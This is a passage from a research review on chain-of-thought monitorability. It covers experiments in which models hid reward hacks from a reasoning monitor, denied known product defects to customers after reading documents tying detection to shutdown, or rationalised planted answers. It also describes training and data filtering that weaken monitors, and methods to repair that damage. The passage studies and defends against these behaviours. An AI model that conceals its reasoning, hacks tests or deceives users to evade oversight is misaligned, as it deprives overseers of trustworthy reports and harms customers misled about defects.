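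In the defect experiment, the researchers had to create the second condition. GPT-OSS-120B almost always told customers the truth, so it had no deception to hide until documents taught it to lie. In reinforcement learning, however, models often learn to exploit badly designed tests without any documents encouraging them, so the effect is more plausible for reward hacking than for lying to customers.

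The documents also supplied the motive by linking detection to shutdown. Public writing is less consistent. Some describes monitors that block actions or trigger a review, and some describes policies against penalising models for what they write in their reasoning. Haskins and colleagues didn't report a version that described the monitor without the threat, so nobody knows how much the threat contributed. Reinforcement learning may make a model more responsive to such information. When Højmark and colleagues applied their method to successive checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly, and their honesty in two tests depended more on what the documents had taught them about the grader.

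Models differ in how well they meet the fourth condition. The credential experiment shows that a remark is easier to leave out than a calculation. The Qwen3-32B result suggests that a model can have something to hide, read about a monitor and still reason openly. Persona training shows that developers could unintentionally make this condition easier to meet.

The last condition is the most doubtful, because SDF is extremely concentrated. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a typical set of 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens about a single claim. That would be 0.0002% of a pretraining corpus of ten trillion tokens. Haskins and colleagues name this concentration as their main limitation and present their results as showing what can happen, not what is likely in today's models.

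Even a large number of documents may have little lasting effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares two copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. Between pretraining and reasoning training, one copy trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well, and the other on the same number about AI systems behaving badly. After reasoning training, the copies still differed on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, but they showed no consistent difference in most tests based on conversations, or in tests where they worked as agents.

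This is evidence against a strong effect from general writing about AI, but it doesn't settle the question. OpenAI measured alignment, not monitorability, which it says could fall as a side effect and leaves to future work. Its documents were about fictional AI systems, whereas those in the defect experiment described a monitor for the model's own reasoning. Anthropic found that the effects of its documents about Claude did persist through reinforcement learning. The two companies' experiments differ in too many ways to show why, but documents about the model itself may have a more lasting effect than documents about AI in general.

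Haskins and colleagues suggest keeping documents about monitoring out of pretraining data, or reducing models' control over their reasoning. Filtering the data would be a low-effort precaution if developers can find the relevant documents, though there is no direct evidence yet that public text has made any released model harder to monitor. Developers have more reason to check the synthetic documents they write themselves than public text, because those documents are concentrated and describe the model being trained on them. If they also explained what the model's monitors look for and what happens after detection, they would resemble Haskins and colleagues' training data much more closely than the public web does.

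## How much post-training contributes in frontier models

It is hard to tell how much post-training has weakened the link between reasoning and output in the largest commercial models. A new release usually differs from the previous one in pretraining, architecture and post-training, and any of these changes could make the model harder to monitor.

The question became more pressing in December 2026, when the AI Security Institute reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. According to the technical report behind that announcement, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), some were weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

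### Two proxies for monitorability

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, from November 2026, is the most direct attempt to separate the causes. It examines how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data each affect a model's no-CoT capability (how hard a problem it can solve without writing any reasoning) and its controllability (how well it follows instructions about its reasoning).

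Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved no-CoT capability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase controllability. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

Pretraining and architecture mainly affect how much of its reasoning a model has to write down, while post-training affects how easily the model can change what it writes. Monitoring is safest when the model has to write down its reasoning and can't easily alter it, but both protections seem to be getting weaker.

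OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that could solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write out every step, and a model that can avoid a word when told to may never do so otherwise. Monitorability can also fall while both proxies stay the same. The small coding model that hid almost all its hacks from Anwar and colleagues' monitor learned to do so from the reward, without being told to, so testing how well it follows instructions might not have revealed the problem.

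### Better pretraining and the need to write

The lifecycle study measures the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing between four equally likely tokens.

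OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most other training methods harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. If this is right, pretraining largely determines how much a model can work out internally, and post-training mostly determines how the model uses that ability.

OpenAI's base models have recently improved much faster than before. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of text from the company's own codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

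The AI Security Institute found that models' ability to solve problems without a chain of thought jumped sharply in the same period. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. Earlier models in the tests had managed problems with an estimated human time of about six minutes at most.

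Models previously needed written reasoning to solve problems that take a student 20 minutes, but Astra can apparently solve some of them without it. Astra may still write out its reasoning on these problems, but monitors can no longer rely on the difficulty of a problem to make it do so.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that the perplexity of a base model strongly predicts the no-CoT capability of the finished models built on it. This supports OpenAI's finding, but a correlation across successive releases has an obvious weakness. Newer models have usually had more reinforcement learning as well as better pretraining, so both would rise together even if only one of them mattered.

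Comparing companies would help show how much post-training contributes, because they post-train their models differently. If two companies' base models had the same perplexity and their finished models had the same no-CoT capability, post-training would probably matter little. draganover asks all the leading companies to publish both figures. They would also need to measure perplexity on the same text, since scores on OpenAI's code can't be compared with scores on other text.

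Astra's architecture may be another reason for the jump. Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers several times before writing each token, so a result from a high layer can return to a low one without being written out. A 60-layer model that runs every layer four times can carry out 240 sequential steps of computation per token, up from 60. This kind of change, draganover argues, can raise no-CoT capability beyond what perplexity alone would predict.

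Looping makes some written steps in the chain of thought unnecessary, but whether the model stops writing them depends partly on what post-training rewards. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) treats reports about Astra's architecture as rumour and questions whether looping has anything to do with hidden reasoning.

Post-training may also contribute a little to no-CoT capability. A length penalty, for instance, rewards a model for doing internally what it used to write down. But a jump from six to 40 minutes is more likely to come from the base model, because OpenAI's pretraining was improving so quickly.

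### Why reinforcement learning gives conflicting results

An earlier result seems to conflict with the lifecycle study. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, reports that controllability falls with more post-training. In its clearest example, the controllability of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model fell by more than a factor of ten as the model learned mathematics through reinforcement learning.

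The March study tested 13 reasoning models on CoT-Control. The frontier models followed between 0.1% and 15.4% of the instructions about their reasoning. They usually interpreted the instructions correctly, and many wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking an instruction but kept breaking it. Larger models did somewhat better, although the gains tapered off with size. Models did worse when they reasoned for longer.

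OpenAI also tried to raise the scores. Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning increased controllability slightly. An automated search for better prompts increased it on the instructions used in the search, but most of the gain disappeared on new kinds of instructions.

The November study's claim is only that reinforcement learning *can* increase controllability, so a training run in which controllability fell does not contradict it. But predicting the effect of the next training run requires knowing what determines whether controllability rises or falls.

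Differences in training tasks may be part of the explanation. In the OLMo-3 run, the reward came from mathematics and did not encourage the model to follow instructions such as reasoning in lowercase or avoiding a word, so the model could lose what little ability it had to follow them. Developers train commercial models on a wider range of tasks, including many that reward following detailed instructions, and this habit may carry over into the models' reasoning.

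Longer reasoning alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold fall in compliance. Reinforcement learning on mathematics tends to produce longer chains of thought, which have more chances to break a rule. Anwar and colleagues correct for length by assuming that compliance is proportional to length to the power −0.368. By that formula, reasoning ten times as long would cut compliance by a factor of only about 2.3. A tenfold fall would need reasoning about 520 times as long, which is implausible.

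But that exponent is an average, and compliance with some rules is much more sensitive to length. Suppose a single slip breaks the rule and each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a slip. A chain of 500 tokens then complies 0.999^500 ≈ 61% of the time, while a chain of 2,800 tokens complies about 6% of the time. Compliance falls tenfold even though the model controls each token equally well. Researchers can check whether length explains a fall in compliance by comparing chains of equal length from before and after training.

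In the AI Security Institute's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, but still struggled to keep this up when their reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words, according to 凤凰网科技. The institute limits this finding to tests in which models received explicit instructions, and gives no figures for how often models omit content in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) found that reinforcement learning had not materially lowered monitorability. This result is easier to reconcile with the lifecycle study because it was based on a monitor's detections, while the lifecycle study measured what models are able to do. During reinforcement learning, a model could become better at controlling its reasoning and still reason openly in tests that give it no incentive to do otherwise.

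The models were also different. *Monitoring Monitorability* covered models from 2025, before OpenAI's perplexity began to fall steeply. If those models had to write out most of their reasoning on hard problems, reinforcement learning couldn't remove much of it without making them worse at the task. The same training might remove more of the written reasoning from a model that can solve many of those problems without it.

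Noise also makes results of this kind less reliable. In the sandbagging test, for example, Guan and colleagues had too few usable problems late in training to report a score.

These explanations are plausible, but they don't fully reconcile the results. In March, OpenAI wrote that it did not yet understand why controllability was so low or whether it would stay low. A proper test would start from one base model, apply several kinds of reinforcement learning, and measure controllability, capability without a chain of thought, and a monitor's accuracy at regular intervals. It would show whether the kind of task matters and whether the monitor's accuracy falls after controllability rises.

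Differences between companies suggest that something other than a model's general ability affects controllability. Cheng (2026) reports in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini models, even weaker ones, tend to have more control over their chains of thought than OpenAI's. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on CoT-Control than any model current in October 2026. Better pretraining can't easily explain why a weaker model has more control. Post-training is a plausible explanation, although the companies' architectures and pretraining data also differ.

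### One model at four stages of training

Public checkpoints of OLMo-3 let researchers follow a single model through post-training. Arav Dhoot tested it after each of four training stages: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference training with DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Dhoot chose 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro that the pretrained model answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. Each prompt contained fake metadata about the question, including a wrong answer. Each checkpoint answered every question 20 times. A language model judged whether the checkpoint had given the planted answer and, if so, whether its reasoning concealed the influence of the metadata.

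| Checkpoint | Gave the planted answer | Concealed the influence when it did |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | about 10% | most often of the four |
| Supervised fine-tuning | nearly twice as often | 43%, the lowest |
| Preference training | slightly less often | over 50% |
| Reinforcement learning | least often of the four | about the same |

The pretrained model's high concealment rate is little evidence that it hides anything in its reasoning, because it hasn't learned to reason before answering. In 85% of the cases, it wrote very long text that often just repeated the question. In most of the others, it gave the answer before the reasoning or wrote no reasoning at all.

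Supervised fine-tuning made the model easier to mislead but also more open about it. In about half of the cases Dhoot examined, it worked out the right answer, pointed out that the metadata contradicted it, and gave the planted answer anyway. After preference training, this open doubt disappeared. The model often rationalised the planted answer instead, by changing a constant or dropping a minus sign so that its calculation arrived there, or by reinterpreting the question to make that answer correct.

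Reinforcement learning had a smaller effect. The model rejected the planted answer more often, sometimes mentioning it and explaining why it was wrong. When it did give the planted answer, it usually cited a less important part of the metadata, such as the success rate listed for the question.

Dhoot also made each checkpoint answer without reasoning. Reasoning reduced the unfaithful behaviour by 11 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and by 13 after reinforcement learning. After preference training, reasoning increased the behaviour by 2 points, which could easily be chance. At that stage, the model seems to have used its reasoning to justify the planted answer about as often as to reject it.

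The rise in concealment after preference training may be partly a selection effect. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives the planted answer in 20 of 100 cases, silently in 8.6 and openly in 11.4, which matches the 43% concealment rate in the table. If preference training taught it to reject the planted answer in 2.8 of the cases where it openly noticed the metadata, the concealment rate would rise to 50% with no increase in silent cases. The follow rate fell only slightly, but a fall of that size would be enough. The altered arithmetic is therefore better evidence of a real change than the concealment rate is.

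A smaller test on 60 GPQA questions gave similar but noisier results. Dhoot used one model family and one simple kind of hint, and relied on Claude to estimate how common each pattern was, so the percentages are approximate. The study is still a reason to look beyond reinforcement learning, because rationalisation replaced open doubt in this model during preference training, which gets much less attention in discussions of monitorability.

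### Learning from earlier models' reasoning

Xiong and colleagues note that developers commonly teach a base model to reason by fine-tuning it on long chains of thought before reinforcement learning. These chains often come from earlier models, as they did for DeepSeek-R1 and some Claude models. A new model can therefore inherit a weak link between reasoning and output from an earlier one, even if its own training puts no pressure on its reasoning.

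Supervised fine-tuning changes the weights so as to increase

log π(z | x) + log π(o | x, z)

for every example in the dataset, with x for the prompt, z for the reasoning and o for the output. There is no advantage term, as there is in reinforcement learning, so every example becomes more likely. If an older model used a hint without mentioning it, the new model learns to give that answer after reasoning that leaves the hint out. A new model that imitated the old one perfectly would have exactly the same coupling on those prompts.

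Filtering the data can make the new model worse than the old one. Suppose an older coding model makes 1,000 attempts. It hacks the tests in 100 of them and mentions the hack in 50. It writes honest code in the other 900, and 450 of those pass. The developer keeps only the attempts that pass, then removes any that a monitor flags. As in the earlier example, the monitor flags 90% of the mentioned hacks, 10% of the unmentioned ones and 10% of the honest attempts.

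| | Passed the tests | Left after the monitor's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Honest code | 450 | 405 |
| Hack, mentioned | 50 | 5 |
| Hack, not mentioned | 50 | 45 |

The filter reduces hacks from 18% of the data to 11%, but the share of hacks that the reasoning doesn't mention rises from 50% to 90%. If the new model hacks in the same proportions, the monitor's recall falls from 50% to 18%. The developer never trained with a reward based on the reasoning, but the filter selected for reasoning that doesn't mention hacks, much as such a reward would. A filter that checked only the code would avoid this.

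Differences in ability between the two models can cause other problems. A more capable model trained to imitate an older model's chain of thought may learn to write the steps that the older model needed without relying on them itself. Its reasoning would then look complete but have little influence on its answer. Conversely, a small model may learn from a larger one to skip steps that it can't do internally, and its answers may no longer follow from what it has written. Coverage scores could miss the first problem, but resampling tests like those of Du and colleagues might detect it.

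Fine-tuning can also raise controllability directly. METR (2026) found that fine-tuning on the kinds of instruction in ReasonIF, a test of how well models follow instructions about their reasoning, increased compliance on CoT-Control by an average of 5.9 percentage points. The gain was still 5.0 points after leaving out the instruction to use uppercase letters, which was very similar in both tests. This is a large increase compared with the 15.4% scored by the best frontier model in OpenAI's March study. METR cautions that the two tests have a similar structure, and that the effect on longer conversations and agents is unclear.

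The cause of a weakness is harder to identify when a new model inherits it from an older one. The new model acquires it in post-training, but the older model may have acquired it from a length penalty, an accidental grader or its own training data. A developer who examined only the latest reinforcement learning run could find nothing wrong with that run.

### How far each trend can be attributed to post-training

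Experiments that change only one cause give the best evidence about its effect, and Google reports one in its safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng quotes. Google analysed a small training run, separate from any production model, that put pressure on the model's chain of thought. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%, while the model used hacking-related terms 61% less often. The share of hacks that were silent rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run.

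In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning made the model mention hacks less often in the first run. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the signs of hacking did, the number of unmentioned hacks rose about fourfold, from 11 to 46 for every 100 hacks at the start. The effect in a full production run could be larger or smaller.

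The evidence suggests that no-CoT capability has improved mainly because of pretraining and architecture. OpenAI's study attributes the improvement to them, and the jump the AI Security Institute measured came soon after OpenAI's pretraining began to improve much faster. Even if a developer stopped putting any kind of pressure on the chain of thought, its models would probably still become able to solve harder problems without one.

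Post-training is a more likely cause of rising controllability. METR increased controllability with fine-tuning alone, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data could also increase it, and the Gemini comparison is hard to explain by general ability. But post-training can also reduce controllability, as the OLMo-3 mathematics run shows. We therefore can't reliably predict a model's controllability from the amount of post-training unless we also know what the training rewarded.

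GPT-6 Astra's lower monitorability scores are the hardest trend to explain because several possible causes changed at once. Astra had a much better base model than its predecessors, reportedly a new kind of architecture, and its own post-training. These changes may also strengthen each other's effects. The invented figures below show a monitor's recall for two base models, each with and without post-training that discourages open reasoning.

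| | Older base model | Newer base model |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure on the reasoning | 90% | 88% |
| Pressure on the reasoning | 85% | 60% |

Recall is 30 points lower in the newer model with pressure than in the older model without it. Better pretraining alone accounts for 2 of these points, and the pressure alone accounts for 5. The other 23 appear only when the two are combined, because the newer model can do without the reasoning that the pressure discourages. Assigning those 23 points to either cause would be misleading. A developer could recover most of them by removing the pressure, even though better pretraining made the pressure so harmful.

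OpenAI could measure post-training's contribution for Astra by applying the same two versions of post-training to Astra's base model and to an older base model. Until someone does this, the lower scores are consistent with either a large or a small contribution.

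## Whether further training can restore the link

In October 2026, Anwar and colleagues tested whether further training could strengthen a weakened link between a model's reasoning and its output. They used three models they had deliberately damaged: GPT-OSS-120B after compression, the small coding model that hid almost all its hacks, and GPT-OSS-120B after training on documents about a monitor. All three became easier to monitor. In the coding and document experiments, much of the gain came from models misbehaving less rather than disclosing misbehavior more often.

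### A reward for reasoning that predicts the output

The reward is the estimate of coupling described earlier. The model makes several attempts at the same prompt x. For an attempt with reasoning z and output o, the reward is

(1 / length of o) × log [ π(o | x, z) / average of π(o | x, z′) ]

where the average covers the reasoning z′ from every attempt at that prompt, including this one.

Suppose a model makes two attempts at a yes-or-no question. In the first, it answers "yes" after reasoning that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. The reasoning in the second gives "yes" a probability of 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the first attempt's reward for a one-token answer is log(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.59. If the model had answered "yes" after the second attempt's reasoning instead, the reward would be log(0.1/0.5) ≈ −1.61. If "yes" had a probability of 0.9 in both attempts, the reward would be log(0.9/0.9)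 = 0, because reading the reasoning wouldn't help predict the answer.

The reward doesn't require labels of good and bad outputs, a monitor's verdict, or a check for correct answers. GRPO already samples several attempts per prompt, so the model doesn't need to generate any extra text. But it must calculate the probability of every output after every chain of thought, which takes 256 calculations for 16 attempts.

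The average could be high even if a few chains were uninformative. Anwar and colleagues therefore cap the reward at the 75th percentile of each group. Making the best chains more informative then earns no extra reward, so the training concentrates on the others. When the researchers rewarded the plain average instead, the models scored lower in every comparison.

A model might also try to raise its reward by repeating its answer in its reasoning. In the information theory paper, Anwar and colleagues told GPT-OSS-120B during training that an evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. With this prompt, 55.1% of chains contained at least two copies of the answer, compared with 3.8% under an ordinary prompt, but the estimated coupling was only slightly higher, at 0.064 compared with 0.051. Repeating an answer does little to raise the reward when the other attempts lead to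 the same answer.

The same paper used the reward to prevent damage during training against a monitor. The coding model stopped hacking, the mathematics model never started, and the monitor stayed accurate on both tasks. The Lean model hacked less but didn't stop.

### Preventing a private code

The model calculates its own reward, so reasoning that only the model can interpret gets as much reward as reasoning in plain English. Anwar and colleagues saw this in a small experiment. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to solve equations such as 32u + 4 = 3044, and rewarded it when it gave the right answer but a monitor that read its reasoning predicted a wrong one. Without the coupling reward, the model left out steps.

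With the coupling reward, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor in one of five runs and partly fooled it in three, sometimes by writing mistakes and then ignoring them. In the fifth run, the monitor had instructions to tolerate missing steps, and the model began to encode its reasoning. This run had by far the highest estimated coupling, but the model became much worse at solving the equations.

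The October method therefore adds a limit on how much the model may change the output that follows a given chain of thought. It measures the change with the χ² divergence, which for a fixed prompt and chain of thought is

χ² = Σ (new probability − old probability)² / old probability

summed over the possible outputs. Suppose that after some piece of reasoning, the old model answers "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time. If the new model answers "yes" 80% of the time after the same reasoning, χ² is 0.1²/0.9 + 0.1²/0.1 ≈ 0.11. If it reverses the two probabilities, so that the reasoning now means the opposite, χ² is about 7.1. The main coding and document experiments used a limit of 0.4. When the measured change exceeds the limit, the training software gives more weight to reducing it.

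The coupling reward acts only on the reasoning tokens and the χ² penalty only on the output tokens, a separation similar to reward targeting in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*. Under this penalty, the model can still choose different reasoning, so its overall behaviour can change a lot.

### Compressed reasoning

Further training raised the compressed GPT-OSS-120B's monitorability score on GPQA-Diamond from 3.480 to 3.657, recovering 56.3% of the loss from compression. The median chain of thought grew from 261 tokens to 384, compared with 881 before compression, so the model kept 80.2% of the token savings. On MMLU-Pro, the model recovered 42.4% of the loss and kept 82.2% of the savings. On AIME, it recovered only 23.6% of the loss and kept 72.5% of the savings. Accuracy rose slightly on all three benchmarks, but on AIME it remained well below its level before compression.

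Longer chains have more room for the reasoning steps that a judge looks for, so a developer might get the same result by compressing less in the first place. Anwar and colleagues also tested a model with only 100 training steps of compression and no repair, which allows a rough comparison.

| Benchmark | Training | Median tokens | Monitorability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 100 steps of compression | 367 | 3.617 | 46.5% |
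| GPQA-Diamond | 200 steps, then repair | 384 | 3.657 | 46.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 100 steps of compression | 115 | 3.910 | 76.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 200 steps, then repair | 119 | 3.908 | 76.7% |
| AIME | 100 steps of compression | 1,583 | 3.734 | 60.8% |
| AIME | 200 steps, then repair | 1,637 | 3.685 | 64.2% |

The two models are almost the same. Repair is useful to a developer who already has an overcompressed model, but this experiment gives little reason to compress heavily and then repair the damage.

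Results on the resampling test, which doesn't depend on a judge, also improved. The share of GPQA-Diamond chains with at least one consequential stretch rose from 37.4% to 41.9%, its level before compression. With only 198 questions, this increase could be due to chance.

### Hidden hacks

Anwar and colleagues trained the concealing coding model with the coupling reward, both with and without the χ² limit, and removed the rewards for passing tests and for satisfying the monitor. The figures after repair are averages over five runs with the limit and three without it.

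| | Hacks | Correct code | Hacks flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Coupling reward alone | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Coupling reward with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Without the limit, the model hacked least and the monitor caught the largest share of the hacks, but more than two-thirds of the attempts were ordinary wrong answers. With the limit, correct code became more than four times as common, although the reward did not depend on correctness.

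The monitor still missed most of the remaining hacks. It missed 654 hacks in 768 attempts before the repair and about 131 per run afterwards. At the earlier detection rate of 1.4%, it would have missed about 202. So roughly 86% of the drop in missed hacks came from the model hacking less, and the rest came from better detection.

The training needs no labels, but Anwar and colleagues used labels to choose the limit. They tried several values and picked 0.4 because it gave the fewest false alarms late in training. To identify false alarms, they needed hidden tests that showed which attempts were hacks. Looser limits gave less consistent results. A developer without such tests would have to choose the limit some other way.

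### Revelation and replacement

Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways for a model that conceals its hacks to become easier to monitor. In revelation, the model keeps hacking but describes the hacks in its reasoning. In replacement, it reasons honestly and writes honest code. The coupling reward doesn't favour either, so the result depends on which kind of reasoning the model can most easily produce.

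To find out which had happened, they had one model write the reasoning and another write the code.

| Reasoning written by | Code written by | Correct code |
|---|---|---|
| Concealing model | Concealing model | 12.0% |
| Concealing model | Repaired model | 10.8% |
| Repaired model | Concealing model | 47.6% |
| Repaired model | Repaired model | 48.2% |

The concealing model wrote correct code about four times as often when it continued from the repaired model's reasoning. It could already turn good reasoning into good code, but rarely wrote such reasoning itself. The repair changed the reasoning the model wrote before its code and barely changed how the model used that reasoning, which is strong evidence that most of the improvement was replacement.

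The repair probably also made some hidden hacks visible to the monitor. On the same problems, the monitor caught 9 hacks before the repair and about 74 per run afterwards. If the repair had only removed hidden hacks, the number caught wouldn't have risen.

### The model that had read about a monitor

The document-trained model also became more honest. It denied real defects in 24.5% of attempts, down from 55.6%, and disclosed them in 74.6%, up from 17.3%. The monitor's recall rose from 39.5% to 93.1%, and its false alarm rate fell from 9.4% to 0.8%.

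One question was whether a product's firmware could expose the names of customers' Wi-Fi networks. Before the repair, the model reasoned that the right public answer was "no" because there was no public advisory about the leak. Afterwards, it noted that internal data confirmed the leak and answered "yes".

The rise in recall is weaker evidence of revelation than it looks. The counts below are calculated from the percentages, and those for after the repair are averages over runs.

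| Denials in 428 attempts | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by the monitor | 94 | about 98 |
| Missed by the monitor | 144 | about 7 |

The monitor caught about as many denials after the repair as before, so recall would also have risen if the model had replaced its hidden denials with the truth and kept making open ones. Anwar and colleagues found that recall rose from 38.6% to 92.6% in scenarios where the model made at least one denial both before and after the repair. But a single scenario can produce both open and hidden denials, so this result doesn't rule out that the model only stopped making the hidden ones. Having the concealing model answer from the repaired model's reasoning, as in the coding experiment, would help show what changed.

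Without the limit, the model disclosed every defect. With it, the denial rate was 14.1% after 500 steps and rose to 24.5% by step 700, although the rate varied widely between runs. The limit compares the new model with the damaged one, so it also preserves any flaws in how the damaged model turns reasoning into answers.

It isn't clear how much this honesty depends on the model's history. GPT-OSS-120B was honest before it learned to lie from the documents, so honest reasoning was probably still easy for it to produce. A model that had never learned to behave well might instead become open about behaving badly, which would at least let its developer see the problem.

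### Undamaged models

Anwar and colleagues also applied the method to a small DeepSeek model that they hadn't damaged. They gave it harmful requests from three safety benchmarks and asked monitors to predict, from part of its reasoning, whether its response would be safe. On SORRY-Bench, GPT-4.1-nano's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy on safe and unsafe responses) rose from 61.3% to 66.1%. The share of unsafe responses stayed at about 22%, so a drop in misbehaviour can't explain the gain. On HarmBench, balanced accuracy rose more, from 60.5% to 70.2%, but unsafe responses also fell from 25.7% to 19.0%.

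The training can also make reasoning much longer. On a set of ethical dilemmas, the length of GPT-OSS-20B's chains of thought roughly doubled after 50 steps and more than tripled after 100. After seeing this, the researchers chose to report the 50-step version. A developer who used compression to save money might not accept the extra cost.

In a June 2026 draft by Anwar and colleagues, Qwen3-32B's reasoning mentioned that it was being tested in 28.1% of responses after the training, up from 11.8%. The model also carried out fewer of the harmful or deceptive tasks it was given, down from 34.2% to 11.5%. The draft does not settle whether the training exposed suspicions that the model already had or changed its behaviour more broadly. This matters to evaluators because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use.

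### Teaching a model to report what influenced it

Researchers at Yale took a more direct approach in *Learning to Be Monitored*. They built pairs of prompts that were identical except for one addition, such as a suggested answer, a new piece of evidence, or pressure to deceive someone. They then trained models to explain in their reasoning what part the addition had played, using three methods:

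- In supervised fine-tuning, a copy of the model wrote examples with the help of extra instructions to explain the addition's role. The model then learned to write similar reasoning without those instructions.
- In on-policy self-distillation, the model wrote its own responses. A frozen copy calculated how likely each token would be with and without the extra instructions, and the model learned to match a mixture of the two.
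- In reinforcement learning, the model earned 4 points if it followed the addition and its reasoning openly said so. It lost 2 points if only the answer or only the reasoning followed the addition, and earned nothing if neither did.

The researchers tested three models with three monitors on 12 tasks from a separate benchmark. Monitorability rose in all 27 combinations of model, training method and monitor, though some gains were close to zero. Reinforcement learning on Mistral Small 3.2 produced the largest gain, from 45.8 to 76.3 out of 100.

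The usual score can overstate such gains because nobody can tell which answers a hint caused. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 80 of 100 attempts with the hint and 40 of 100 without it, and a monitor flags 48 of the 80. The hint must have caused at least 40 of those answers. If it caused exactly 40, the monitor might have flagged all of them, or only 8 if its other 40 flags went to answers the hint didn't cause. Its true recall could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 100%, and the usual score is the upper end of that range. When the researchers used the lower end instead, scores still rose in 26 of the 27 combinations, and Mistral's rose from 36.6 to 61.6.

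In one published example, training seems to have made the models reveal a reason for their answer that the original model left out. In the prompt, a product manager must decide how to advertise a VPN app that secretly collects user data, and downloads may suffer if the description doesn't stress privacy. The original model wrote that it must refuse to deceive customers, then chose privacy as the selling point anyway. After training, the models gave similar answers but openly linked them to the pressure for downloads. Two of the monitors never flagged the original reasoning in four tries but flagged the new reasoning every time.

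The reinforcement learning reward could teach a model to give in more often to pressure to deceive, because the model gets 4 points for giving in and admitting it but none for resisting. A developer who used this reward would need to watch for this effect. The tests also covered only influences planted in the prompt, and did not include instructions to hide them.

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes a remedy for models that learn to exploit a faulty reward without mentioning it. A language model reads attempts that earned different rewards and guesses what the reward favours. The researchers keep the guess that most helps an untrained model earn reward, and add it to the prompts during training. Monitorability rose by an average of 24 points on one measure and 42 on another. In its reasoning, a coding model wrote "We need to produce buggy solution".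 Like the coupling reward, this method doesn't require knowing the hack in advance.

### The case against training the reasoning

All these methods put pressure on the chain of thought, which many researchers want developers to avoid. OpenAI's policy against grading reasoning during reinforcement learning, read literally, would rule out the coupling reward because that reward scores every chain of thought.

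However, unlike a monitor's verdict, the coupling reward doesn't penalise any particular statement, so the model loses no reward for an admission and may earn some if the admission makes the output easier to predict. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that reasoning has stayed legible under pressure in some settings, and argues that developers can predict which rewards will make it unmonitorable. In the equation experiment, encoding appeared when the model also earned reward for fooling a monitor. The October repairs removed such rewards, so the models gained no reward from concealment. That is a good reason to keep repair as a separate stage of training.

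The developer also needs a way to tell whether the repair worked. Anwar and colleagues judged the results with the monitors and hidden tests, which they had kept out of the reward. In the coding experiment, however, they had also used them to choose the limit. A better score from a monitor is much weaker evidence that the repair worked if the developer used that monitor's verdicts as the reward.

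Repair did not return controllability to its original level. Compression had roughly doubled GPT-OSS-120B's controllability, to 6.07% after correcting for length. After the repair, it was 5.95% with a stricter limit and 6.99% with a looser one. The model wrote more informative reasoning but kept its greater ability to change that reasoning on request. The level is still low, and Anwar and colleagues report this test only for the compression experiment.

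In all three repairs, the researchers had created the fault themselves and knew how to find it. They also repaired each model by training it on the same kind of task that had damaged it. The compressed model recovered least on AIME, which was further from the training data. The developer of a commercial model may not know which tasks are affected, and would have to train on a much wider range. Nobody has yet shown that the method can repair a weakness that arose by accident in a frontier model.

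It is also unknown whether a repair would survive later training. Xiong and colleagues found that the effect of ordinary reinforcement learning on monitorability depends strongly on the data, so later training could preserve the repair or undo it. In the coding experiment, when the repaired model continued from the concealing model's reasoning, it wrote correct code only 10.8% of the time, no more often than the concealing model did. The repaired model had mostly stopped producing that kind of reasoning, but it still tended to write bad code after it, so it might quickly return to hidden hacks if later training again rewarded passing the visible tests.
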